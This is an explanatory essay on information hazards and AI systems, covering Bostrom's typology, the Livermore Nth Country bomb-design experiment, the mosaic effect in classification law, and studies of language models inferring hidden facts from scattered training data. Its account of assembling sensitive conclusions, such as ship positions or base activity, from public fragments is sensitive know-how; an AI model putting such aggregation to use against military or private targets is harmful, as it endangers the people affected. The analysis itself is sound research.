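# Information hazards and AI systems that gather knowledge: is reading and keeping sensitive material a risk in itself?

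## What is an information hazard, and how can an AI system come to hold one?

An information hazard is the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genome of a lethal virus is the usual example, but the term also covers trade secrets, medical diagnoses and the result of a football match that someone has recorded to watch later. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can harm people. Biosecurity researchers adopted the term, and since about 2021 researchers who study language models (AI systems that learn from text and generate it) have used it too.

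AI systems pose a problem that Bostrom's catalogue mentions only briefly. A capable system reads far more than any person, keeps some of it, and can combine facts that no single reader would have seen together. It could come to hold defence plans, or methods relevant to weapons, without anyone giving it a secret. Whether that is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense depends on what his definition covers and where an AI system fits into it.

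### What the definition covers

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may do harm directly or enable an agent to do it. Because the information must be true, the definition excludes a leaflet that wrongly calls a carcinogenic drug safe and a chatbot's invented chemistry, however much harm they cause.

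The definition also concerns information that spreads or might spread, so possession alone doesn't qualify. A fact poses no hazard if its holder (a person, an organisation or an AI system that has the information in usable form) could never pass it on or do harm with it. But most holders can leak, sell or lose what they have, so "potential" dissemination covers many cases of possession. Reading also spreads information, because an AI system that takes in a document becomes one more holder of what it contains.

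Convergence Analysis, a research group, published a guide to the concept because people often misread it in two ways. First, the term covers information that might cause harm, not only information that does, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. There must still be a specific reason to suspect harm, or the term would apply to all of biology. When there is only a vague sense that harm is possible, the guide recommends "potential information hazard". Second, the term includes information that harms people other than those who learn it, and these cases are the most worth worrying about. Some people use it only for information that harms the person who learns it, as a spoiler does.

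### Bostrom's types

Bostrom names about thirty types of information hazard, and a handful of them are relevant to AI. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible helps further.

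An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to information that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens that search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give historical cases in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to do the same. Because of this kind of hazard, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits the citations for a paragraph about hazards already in print. Attention hazards matter a great deal for AI because much of what a model reads is already public, and a system that can sort this material by potency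 does the adversary's searching for him.

The simplest type is an *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent becomes stronger by learning something, as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. A *knowing-too-much hazard* endangers whoever holds the information. After Stalin's wife died in 1932, two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. A company whose model had absorbed a country's defence plans might become a target for similar reasons, though with less severe consequences.

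The type of information hazard closest to this report's subject is what Bostrom calls *information infrastructure misuse*, in which a system serves a harmful purpose while working exactly as its designers intended. His example is a government database on citizens. Even someone who trusts the government that builds it may fear a later one that inherits it, since a future Stalin could search old emails that people wrote before they had any reason to be careful. The risk comes from gathering so much information in one place, and doesn't depend on anyone hacking or breaking the database.

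### Channel or agent

Under this definition, an AI system can be either a channel through which other people obtain knowledge or the agent that the knowledge enables to cause harm.

Most writing on language models treats them as channels for information. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models (2021)*, an early and influential survey of the field that adopted Bostrom's term, covers models that leak true sensitive information and models that correctly infer it. A model can leak only what it has taken in, but it might infer something that nobody ever wrote down. A related taxonomy, reproduced in *The AI risk repository (2024)*, classed leaks as "observed" and correct inference as "anticipated", which reflects the evidence of the early 2020s.

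An AI system can be dangerous even if all the information it passes on is public. *No More, No Less (2026)* accepts that the dangerous information exists elsewhere and attributes the risk to a model's ability to explain it, step by step, to people who lack the education to follow the original sources. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, which could give accurate information on risky subjects that was publicly accessible but hard to find. A model can also have dangerous knowledge without sharing it. The tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)* cover both what models know about hazardous biology and chemistry and how readily they refuse to provide it.

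Bostrom used the term "artificial intelligence hazard" for threats that come mainly from a program's own cognitive sophistication, and much less from any machinery it controls at the outset. He imagined a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers but talks or hacks its way out. He thought a system would have to be very advanced to be a threat through its own ingenuity. He kept this hazard separate from the hazards of information systems because a category broad enough for every risk from intelligence would group together things with little in common. His scheme usually treats risks from AI as consequences of technological development.

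So the typology has no category for an AI system that becomes more dangerous by reading something, though the definition arguably covers this case, since "some agent" need not be human. This matters for safeguards because training a model to refuse dangerous questions reduces how much dangerous knowledge it passes on to users, but by itself does little about what the model could do with that knowledge in its own work.

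### Four ways of taking in material

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. By the end, as Millière describes, the weights encode much of the knowledge in that text, including expert knowledge of medicine, chemistry and weapons. This knowledge isn't stored in separate files that someone could search by subject.

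*Apertus (2026)* describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens from roughly 1,800 languages. The model is open-weight, meaning its weights are public and anyone can run and alter it. Its developers used a training method that suppresses memorisation, the retention of text closely enough to reproduce it, and the model kept its performance on tasks. A model can evidently retain knowledge from a text without retaining its exact wording.

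The *context* is the text a model can use while it answers, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Reading this text does not change the model's weights. According to *Apertus 1.5 (2026)*, the successor model takes up to 262,144 tokens, perhaps two novels' worth. The original model's pretraining text would fill that space about 57 million times. A model may also use its context poorly. After one round of training on shorter texts, the smaller version of the new model fell from 54.8 to 8.3 on a long-context test at full length, and the developers had to add another training stage to address this.

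*Retrieval* fetches documents from a search engine or database into the context when a task needs them, so a model can supply facts it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. The model could still answer questions on the subject effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. It is less clear whether such a model would have found the right paper unaided. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may hold for models, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

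*Persistent memory* consists of notes or records that a system stores outside its weights and can read in later sessions. For example, a coding assistant might keep notes about a client's network so that it doesn't have to ask the same questions again. If the notes are ordinary text, an operator can read and delete them, which is hard to do with information in the weights. But notes also accumulate, and one file can end up holding the contents of a hundred unremarkable conversations. The whole system, including its search tool and notes, may therefore hold information that the model's weights do not contain.

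### One document, from reading to use

Reading, retaining, combining and using information are separate steps, but people who worry about what AI systems know often treat them as one. Suppose a county council gives notice that a lane beside an air base will close for three nights in March so that wide loads can get through.

A web crawler could collect the notice for a pretraining set, or an assistant planning someone's drive could fetch it into its context. What the system retains depends on how it read the notice. One short notice among trillions of tokens may leave nothing in the weights that anyone could extract. The context contains the notice word for word, but only until the session ends. If the assistant writes "lane closed, three nights, March" in its persistent memory, the line will still be there in June.

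Now suppose the same system also has a contractor's advertisement for radar technicians and a line from a published budget. Together with the notice, they suggest that the base is getting a new radar, and roughly when. This is the mosaic effect, in which facts that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive in combination. It can happen even if the system retains nothing, since all three documents could be in its context together for ten minutes. If there is an information hazard here, it is the conclusion rather than any of the documents, and only if the conclusion is true.

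The assistant would most likely use the conclusion to suggest another road. It could also tell a curious user what is happening at the base, which would make it a channel, or use the conclusion in a task of its own, which would make it the agent.

Lewis and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a piece of a puzzle is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous. The risk in the road notice therefore depends on what else its holder has, and a system that has read much of the public record is missing fewer pieces than most holders. But the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions don't fully convey, and more reading may not supply it.

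### Is knowledge inert until someone uses it?

Some writers think the danger arises only at the last step, when someone uses the knowledge. Wolpert (2005), in *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?*, held that reliable scientific knowledge is value-free, that technology is different, and that scientists are not responsible for the technological applications of their work. On a view like this, even a weapon design does no harm until someone uses it.

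Treating knowledge as dangerous can also do harm. In 2013, researchers believed they had found a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for security reasons. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterial strains, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins would not work.

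Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, argues against a view closely related to Wolpert's, that people may decide what to study or publish without morally appraising the likely uses. Most people expect an arms manufacturer to consider who will misuse its product. They expect the same of a firm whose cleaning chemicals can go into illegal drugs, even though the firm neither intends nor commits the misuse. Knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so Douglas argues that the same expectation should apply to researchers. He then examines four arguments that might exempt them. He finds the appeal to a division of moral labour the most promising, but concludes that it supports only a very weak version of the view. I think this is right as far as it goes, but the argument is about likely use, so it gives no reason to fear knowledge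 that will never reach anyone who would misuse it.

The claim that some knowledge is dangerous wherever it is held needs further support. The computer scientist Bill Joy gave one argument for it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The technologies he feared, including genetic engineering and nanotechnology, would require neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, so knowledge alone would enable people to use them. Another argument is that knowledge is hard to contain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that people who download a model's weights can copy, modify and redistribute them, and the developer can neither see nor influence what they do. A developer who finds something dangerous in such a model after release can't recall the copies.

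How dangerous it is to hold information depends on who holds it and who could get it from them. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a potential bioterrorist does, because holders differ in money, equipment and skill.

The risk of holding sensitive knowledge also depends on what has to happen before it is used. The knowledge in a book is used only if a person opens the book, understands it and decides to act. An AI system that can carry out tasks may do all of this itself, so the comparison with a weapon design on a shelf fits such a system less well than it fits a library.

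## Can secrets be assembled from ordinary sources?

In the early 1960s, four states had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about what they called the Nth country problem. Nobody knew how many more states would follow, or whether a government would need to steal secrets to design a bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed weapons for the US government, investigated the second question by asking beginners to design a bomb using a library.

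### The Nth Country Experiment

According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the laboratory wanted to see whether "a few capable physicists", unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and limited to unclassified technology, could produce a credible weapon design. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden's thesis was on liquid helium. At his interview, Selden tried to recall all the nuclear physics he could, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

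The three could read anything unclassified, provided they could identify every source. They could also ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, which the staff based only on published techniques. Every question and answer had to be in writing, because a raised eyebrow could give something away (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). They were to assume that their imaginary country could make any material into any shape, so they didn't have to consider manufacturing. Because US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, the three needed security clearances to work on their own ideas.

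The physicists found material easily but took much longer to turn it into a design. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden recalls going to the library, looking under every relevant subject and stumbling from one article or book to the next. The physicists later described three levels of understanding. They judged that an open policy study had already reached the first, the basic concepts. The second gave them a complete early design by December 1965. The third, which they had not foreseen, came from another year of calculation. They had expected to finish in a month or two, and they wrote that they would have handed in the earlier design if they had known how long the rest would take. In later briefings they said that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, so someone using the open literature still had to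 know what to work out from it.

They submitted their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory staged a "hypothetical test" of the design the following April.

The three also kept a log of possible leaks. Selden once heard the word "detonation" through an office wall and left the room. Another time, a secretary hurried round the building collecting notices for a seminar about a particular isotope, because someone had handed them out before they were declassified. The physicists concluded that the isotope mattered to the laboratory. They remarked that they would not have counted any of these chance hints as leaks if the source had been ignorant of weapons. A casual comment became informative only when the listener knew that the speaker knew the secret. The seminar notices were an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and the effort to retrieve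 them made the hazard worse.

### How good was the design?

Dobson and Selden learned how their design had been judged only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who had coordinated the exchanges, told them it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more critical in the review that Frank printed with the design. Censors have blacked out most of it. In what remains, they reported that the laboratory's detailed calculations, using computer codes the beginners didn't have, disagreed with two of the beginners' figures. They thought confidence in the expected yield (the size of the explosion) "unwarranted". They also noted that the three had chosen the harder of two known approaches partly because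 it was the more appealing problem, while a real government might have cared more about quick results.

The historian Alex Wellerstein built on this critique in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), pointing out that nothing legible in the summary report shows anyone except the designers expecting the bomb to work as planned. The public learned of Frank's compliment from a recollection several decades later, and "same order of magnitude" could cover a wide range. Wellerstein argued that the hard part of weapon design since the 1940s has been gaining confidence that a design will behave as predicted, which the established powers did through thousands of test explosions. He suspected that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it worked at all, and called it unwarranted to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

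Some of the documents the National Security Archive has since published weaken Wellerstein's case. In the 1969 report, Frank tells his audience that the physicists used only unclassified sources and that they succeeded, and says both facts are unclassified. A State Department notice from the period also describes the design as workable. The laboratory evidently considered the experiment a success at the time, and Wellerstein had less evidence of this when he wrote. But the details an outsider would need to check the design are still secret, and Eby and Germain could be right to doubt the yield even if the bomb would have exploded in some way.

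The success also depended on who the beginners were and what help they had. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could use a weapons laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built the first one, told Congress in 1945 that this had been the big secret and that the explosion had revealed it. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes the remark and adds that every would-be nuclear power since August 1945 has had the same head start.

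Basic design has seldom held weapons programmes back. The experiment's rules left out the making of nuclear material, yet Burr calls access to that material the most significant barrier to proliferation, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* comes to the same conclusion. An appendix to the 1967 report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. Frank doubted that a few stolen pages could transfer a bomb from one country to another, since the understanding behind them, much of it tacit knowledge, is harder to pass on.

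John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, repeated the exercise on a small scale in the 1970s by drawing up his own bomb design. Critics objected, as Wellerstein does to the Livermore design, that nobody can have much confidence in a weapon worked out from first principles on paper.

Capable newcomers can use library sources to produce something that specialists take seriously, but they have much more trouble finding out whether it is correct. This matters because an information hazard has to be true, and a person who assembles a secret from fragments may not know whether it is true.

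### The mosaic effect

When the Department of Energy released the 1967 report, it withheld the whole bibliography, although every item in it was a public document. The most likely reason is that the list would show a reader which few of the many thousands of publications on physics and engineering are worth combining.

Intelligence agencies assume that their opponents look for such combinations, and American courts have adopted the idea. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which analysts fit thousands of innocuous pieces together until they can see how the whole operates. Agencies usually make this argument when they refuse a Freedom of Information Act request on the grounds that a document, though harmless by itself, could reveal something secret when combined with other information. According to Just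 Security, a law and policy website, the government has relied on the argument increasingly since the September 2001 attacks.

A related rule, classification by compilation, lets officials classify a collection whose contents are all unclassified. The US classification system rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and NASA's regulation under that order, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), sets out the test. Officials may classify a compilation if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. However large the collection is, the additional information must therefore be sensitive enough to classify on its own.

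The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Information Environment* (2025) a hypothetical case in which public sources reveal an aircraft carrier's movements. A newspaper announces that the ship is deploying and mentions how many people are aboard. A Navy press release confirms when it reached and left a scheduled port. Relatives in an online support group post photographs from a holiday visit to the quayside, and a ship-tracking website lists coordinates. Someone who combined these could project the carrier's route and work out where to attack it at sea or sabotage it in port. GAO's investigators found tracking data and family posts of this kind online, and Pentagon security officials told them the scenario was realistic. In 2011 the Defense Intelligence Agency described a real case, in which a military enthusiast's social media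 posts had revealed details of American air operations over Libya.

The Navy wrote only one of the four items in the carrier example. Classifying an official summary of the ship's movements would prevent a careless officer from publishing it, but relatives, newspapers and tracking sites would keep supplying the pieces.

### Should anyone classify a collection of public facts?

For this reason some specialists think that classification by compilation is usually a mistake. Arvin Quist, a classification expert, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on his 1992 article, that if each item is public, an adversary can collect the same items, so classifying the collection costs money, protects nothing and makes the rest of the system look foolish. He relied on the Department of Energy's "keystone principle", which forbids officials to divide a secret into parts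 that are all unclassified. If a collection of public items does reveal a secret, he reasoned, someone made an error earlier, and the remedy is to classify one of the key items. Quist would allow officials to classify a compilation when the compiler has added something sensitive, such as an expert's judgement about which sources are reliable. On that view, it is reasonable to protect the Livermore bibliography, since three physicists spent years finding out which sources belonged in it.

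Quist illustrates how awkward the alternative can be with a puzzle from an earlier writer. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. That leaves it unclear whether a list of 23, or of 499, is classified. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and the official who has to apply one ends up inventing it.

The courts have been more sympathetic to the agencies. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the full set, noting that 168 people could each have asked for one unit's ratings. The appeals court reversed, relying on sworn statements from generals that the Army had always regarded the information as classified and that the full set was more sensitive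 than its parts. By then the Army had rewritten its regulation to classify each unit's ratings, as Quist recommends.

Critics of the mosaic argument accept that harmless pieces of information can add up to something sensitive. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact and said the dispute was over its use as an argument for secrecy. David Pozen made a well-known version of this complaint in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* summarised his view as being that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse. An official who invokes it doesn't have to show that a document is harmful, only that it might help somebody who already has the other pieces, which is true of almost any document. The person requesting the document can't easily answer, because nobody outside the agency knows what the other pieces are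 or who has them. Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, told Defense Media Network in 2011 or soon after that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding whatever an agency considers dangerous.

The agencies reply that outsiders are badly placed to judge. A federal appeals court reasoned in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) that what seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the situation. In a 1978 case about the titles of National Security Council studies, the Council's staff secretary swore that even the unclassified titles, read together, would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the president and how his government responded to events. The court accepted this and let the Council withhold the list.

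The agencies are right that they can see more of the picture than a judge can, but this also makes their claims hard to check. The test under the executive order partly solves this problem because it requires that the set reveal a specific association. If an official can describe that association to a judge in private, the judge can assess it. In the 1978 case, the staff secretary came close to doing so, and the court's response was similarly specific. It left open a later request for the same titles in scrambled order, since much of the sensitive information lay in their sequence and dates. An official who can say only that a document might fit into some larger picture has not answered Pozen's objection.

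### Why a set can reveal what no part does

Quist also argued from arithmetic that a compilation of unclassified items can't damage national security. He reasoned that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This wrongly assumes that the damage from a set of documents is the sum of the damage from each.

Let *S* be the secret and *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ the documents. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. *H*(*S* | *D*) is the uncertainty about *S* that remains for someone who has read *D*, and *I*(*S*; *D*) is the amount by which reading *D* reduced it. In its purest form, the mosaic effect is the case in which

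*I*(*S*; *D*ᵢ) ≈ 0 for every single document *i*, but *H*(*S* | *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ) ≈ 0.

Anyone who reads one document knows almost nothing more about the secret than before. Anyone who reads them all knows the secret.

Two short strings of digits can produce this effect. Suppose the message is 1011, and four coin tosses, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, give 0110. Adding the message and the tosses digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 makes 0, gives 1101. Alice gets the tosses, 0110, and Bob gets the sum, 1101.

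Alice's string, 0110, is a record of coin tosses that had nothing to do with the message. Bob's string, 1101, was computed from the message but is no more useful to him. There are sixteen possible four-digit messages, and for each of them exactly one run of coin tosses would have produced 1101. All sixteen runs were equally likely, so Bob has no reason to favour one message over another. If Alice and Bob add their strings in the same way, they get the message, 1011. Cryptographers call this method secret sharing and use it when they want no single person to be able to open something alone.

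If all sixteen messages were equally likely to begin with, the message holds four bits of information. Writing *A* for Alice's string and *B* for Bob's, the accounts come out like this:

*I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = *I*(*S*; *A*) + *I*(*S*; *B* | *A*) = 0 + 4.

The last term is what a person who already has Alice's string learns from Bob's. Bob's string reveals nothing by itself, but it gives that person the whole secret. How revealing a document is therefore depends on what its reader already has, so we can't judge it by inspecting the document alone. The rule of thumb from Lewis and colleagues about missing puzzle pieces is an informal version of this point.

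Quist's sum therefore fails, because publishing either string alone does no damage and publishing both reveals the message. His keystone principle works better, since keeping either string secret protects the message completely. He also wanted officials to assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released, and an official who followed this advice would never publish the second string. But the official would have to know what else is public and control at least one essential piece, and neither condition holds for the carrier. The keystone principle is also hard to apply to the silos, because no single location is the keystone.

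Ordinary documents usually narrow the possibilities a little at a time, and rarely split a secret as cleanly as the two strings do. For example, a ship might be in any of 8,000 squares of sea, with each of three reports consistent with one square in twenty. One report leaves 400 squares, which may be too many to search. If each report rules out squares independently of the others, the second leaves 20 and the third leaves one. Each report is informative, but the ship becomes findable only with the third. If one report is wrong, however, the remaining square will not contain the ship.

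### Undiscovered public knowledge

The same process can find medical treatments. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published an example of what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", a conclusion that follows from published work but that nobody has drawn. It concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One body of research, about 2,000 articles, linked the condition to thick blood, clumping platelets and overreactive blood vessels. Another, about 1,000 articles, reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less reactive. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

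Researchers at Albany Medical College then gave 32 patients either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported the researchers' conclusion that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the onset of attacks. He took this as support for his wider claim that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. One small trial is modest evidence for a treatment, but it shows that reading across two fields had produced a hypothesis worth testing.

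Other people could test Swanson's idea openly and inexpensively, an advantage the Livermore physicists lacked. In both cases, reading produced an untested idea that no one had reason to rely on until an experiment confirmed it. The fish-oil articles contained nothing that an official would have thought to withhold. The connection had stayed hidden because people who read about Raynaud's disease seldom read about fish oil.

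## Can an AI system piece together sensitive knowledge from harmless documents?

A large language model has probably been trained on texts about both fish oil and Raynaud's disease, along with shipping notices, planning applications and maintenance manuals. It could combine this information through its weights, since a model can draw on facts it learned separately, or can absorb during training a conclusion that no training text states. It could also search for documents and combine what they contain in its context.

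Researchers call the inference that happens in the weights out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. For example, someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has apparently combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner without writing the year down. Evans says researchers often can't be sure whether a model worked out such an answer or memorised it, so many experiments use invented facts.

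### Which city is City 50337?

If a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, hints of it may remain scattered through other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a missing fact from such hints, using harmless puzzles in place of dangerous knowledge. In one puzzle, they gave code names to five large cities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on a small set of new texts. Each text gave only the distance or compass direction between two places, nearly always a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away, and none identified City 50337 as Paris.

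Distances can identify a city by elimination. Someone who knows only that a place is about 16,960 km from Sydney can't tell whether it is Paris, Halifax in Canada or Conakry in Guinea, which are all roughly that far away. If the place is also about 11,650 km from Santiago in Chile, it can't be Halifax, which is 8,700 km from Santiago, or Conakry, which is 7,700 km from it. Only Paris and a patch of the Atlantic north-west of Scotland fit both distances. A third distance, 6,480 km from Nairobi, rules out the patch of sea, which is about 7,800 km from Nairobi.

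The distances in the training data were less exact than this. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, so City 50337 was listed as 16,900 km from Sydney in one text and 11,800 km from Santiago in another. London fits those two figures about as well as Paris does. The model had to combine many distances to tell them apart, and it had distances from 500 known cities to each coded city.

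The researchers trained ten versions of GPT-3.5 in this way. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to identify a dish from the city's country. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they assigned the correct one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

A likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly where Paris is. Linking the code to Paris reduces the model's errors on thousands of distance questions at once, so training strengthens that link. Evans suggests that in cases like this some of the reasoning happens during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

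The other four tasks had nothing to do with geography.

| Task | What each training text contained | What the model had to work out | How well it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one toss | How biased the coin was | All models leaned towards a bias of 0.8 over 0.7, but models trained on 0.8 leaned further. This sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly |
| Functions | One input and its output | A rule such as "add 14" | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
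| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden digit | GPT-3.5 put an average probability of 80% on the correct digit |

A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is famous. To control for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often a trained model gave the same answer when they asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they compared the trained model with one without the extra training. The trained models did better in both comparisons.

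The researchers also put up to 200 of the training texts directly into GPT-3.5's context and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had already reached the answer during training, rather than recalling the texts and working it out when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given, though the researchers warn that the two may differ in more than size.

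The method worked only for famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. In both cases the model's existing biases outweighed the evidence. That is a serious weakness in a system that might be used to find military sites, which are often obscure.

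The models were also given a lot of help. A standing instruction described them as working for a GPS company that gave cities code numbers, which made it clear that each code stood for a city. They were given about 5,000 examples for each hidden place. A real secret may have left traces in only three documents, with no common label to connect them. The models did poorly in the mixture task, where the researchers removed the labels. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because that would take much more complex reasoning.

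### Joining two facts

The same year, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* that models almost always failed at what looks like an easier problem. They trained open-weight models, mainly a version of Meta's Llama 2, on facts about invented people. One text might say that a person was born in 2000, and another that a second person was born in the same year as the first. The researchers then asked when the second person was born. The model was right 5.0% of the time, the same as guessing among the twenty possible years. It scored 6.0% when the two facts were next to each other in training, and 100% when both were in the context.

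Training the model on worked examples of the inference hardly helped. Training it to recall the relevant facts before answering helped when it had to compare two birth years, but not when it had to recall how one person was related to another. The researchers concluded that the model had difficulty retrieving the facts rather than reasoning about them.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the city experiment, thousands of texts pointed to one answer, about which the model had already learned a great deal. The model had learned nothing about the invented people beforehand, and connecting them would not have reduced its error on any single training example.

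In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested when models can combine facts. They taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could repeat each fact, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. They also succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

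That last result matters for sensitive material because a new document about a base or a supplier would usually contain at least one familiar name, and one familiar fact may be enough to connect the document to the rest of what the model has learned.

The failures probably happen because of how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text. Information passes upwards through a stack of layers, once for each token. To find where Russ's spouse was born without writing anything down, the model must retrieve "Hay" in a lower layer, then use it to retrieve "Showing" in a higher one. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the facts into layers in the right order, but this did not help.

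Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason by training a small eight-layer model from scratch. When the model learned individual facts, the lower layers looked them up and the upper layers learned only to pass the answer on. Two-step questions then required the upper layers to do a look-up, which they had not been trained to do. Performance improved substantially when the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model in effect ran the same layers twice. The weakness may therefore belong to current designs rather than to language models in general.

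Larger and newer models do better, but still unevenly. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, again without letting them write out any reasoning, and used only facts that each model could recall individually. Three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, joined two facts correctly every time when the facts were in the context, but only 37% to 64% of the time from memory. They joined four or more facts from memory correctly at most 12% of the time. Accuracy also fell with longer chains when the facts were in the context, and Kimi dropped from 99% with three facts to 29% with six.

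Smaller models can struggle even when they are given the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the best models with 8 billion weights scored about 50% on a two-step question about birth years, where guessing would score 33%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the question came after 500 tokens of unrelated text. For larger models, Evans recommends recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as a notable update on the earlier work. According to the title of one post, recent models can combine two or three facts without writing anything down.

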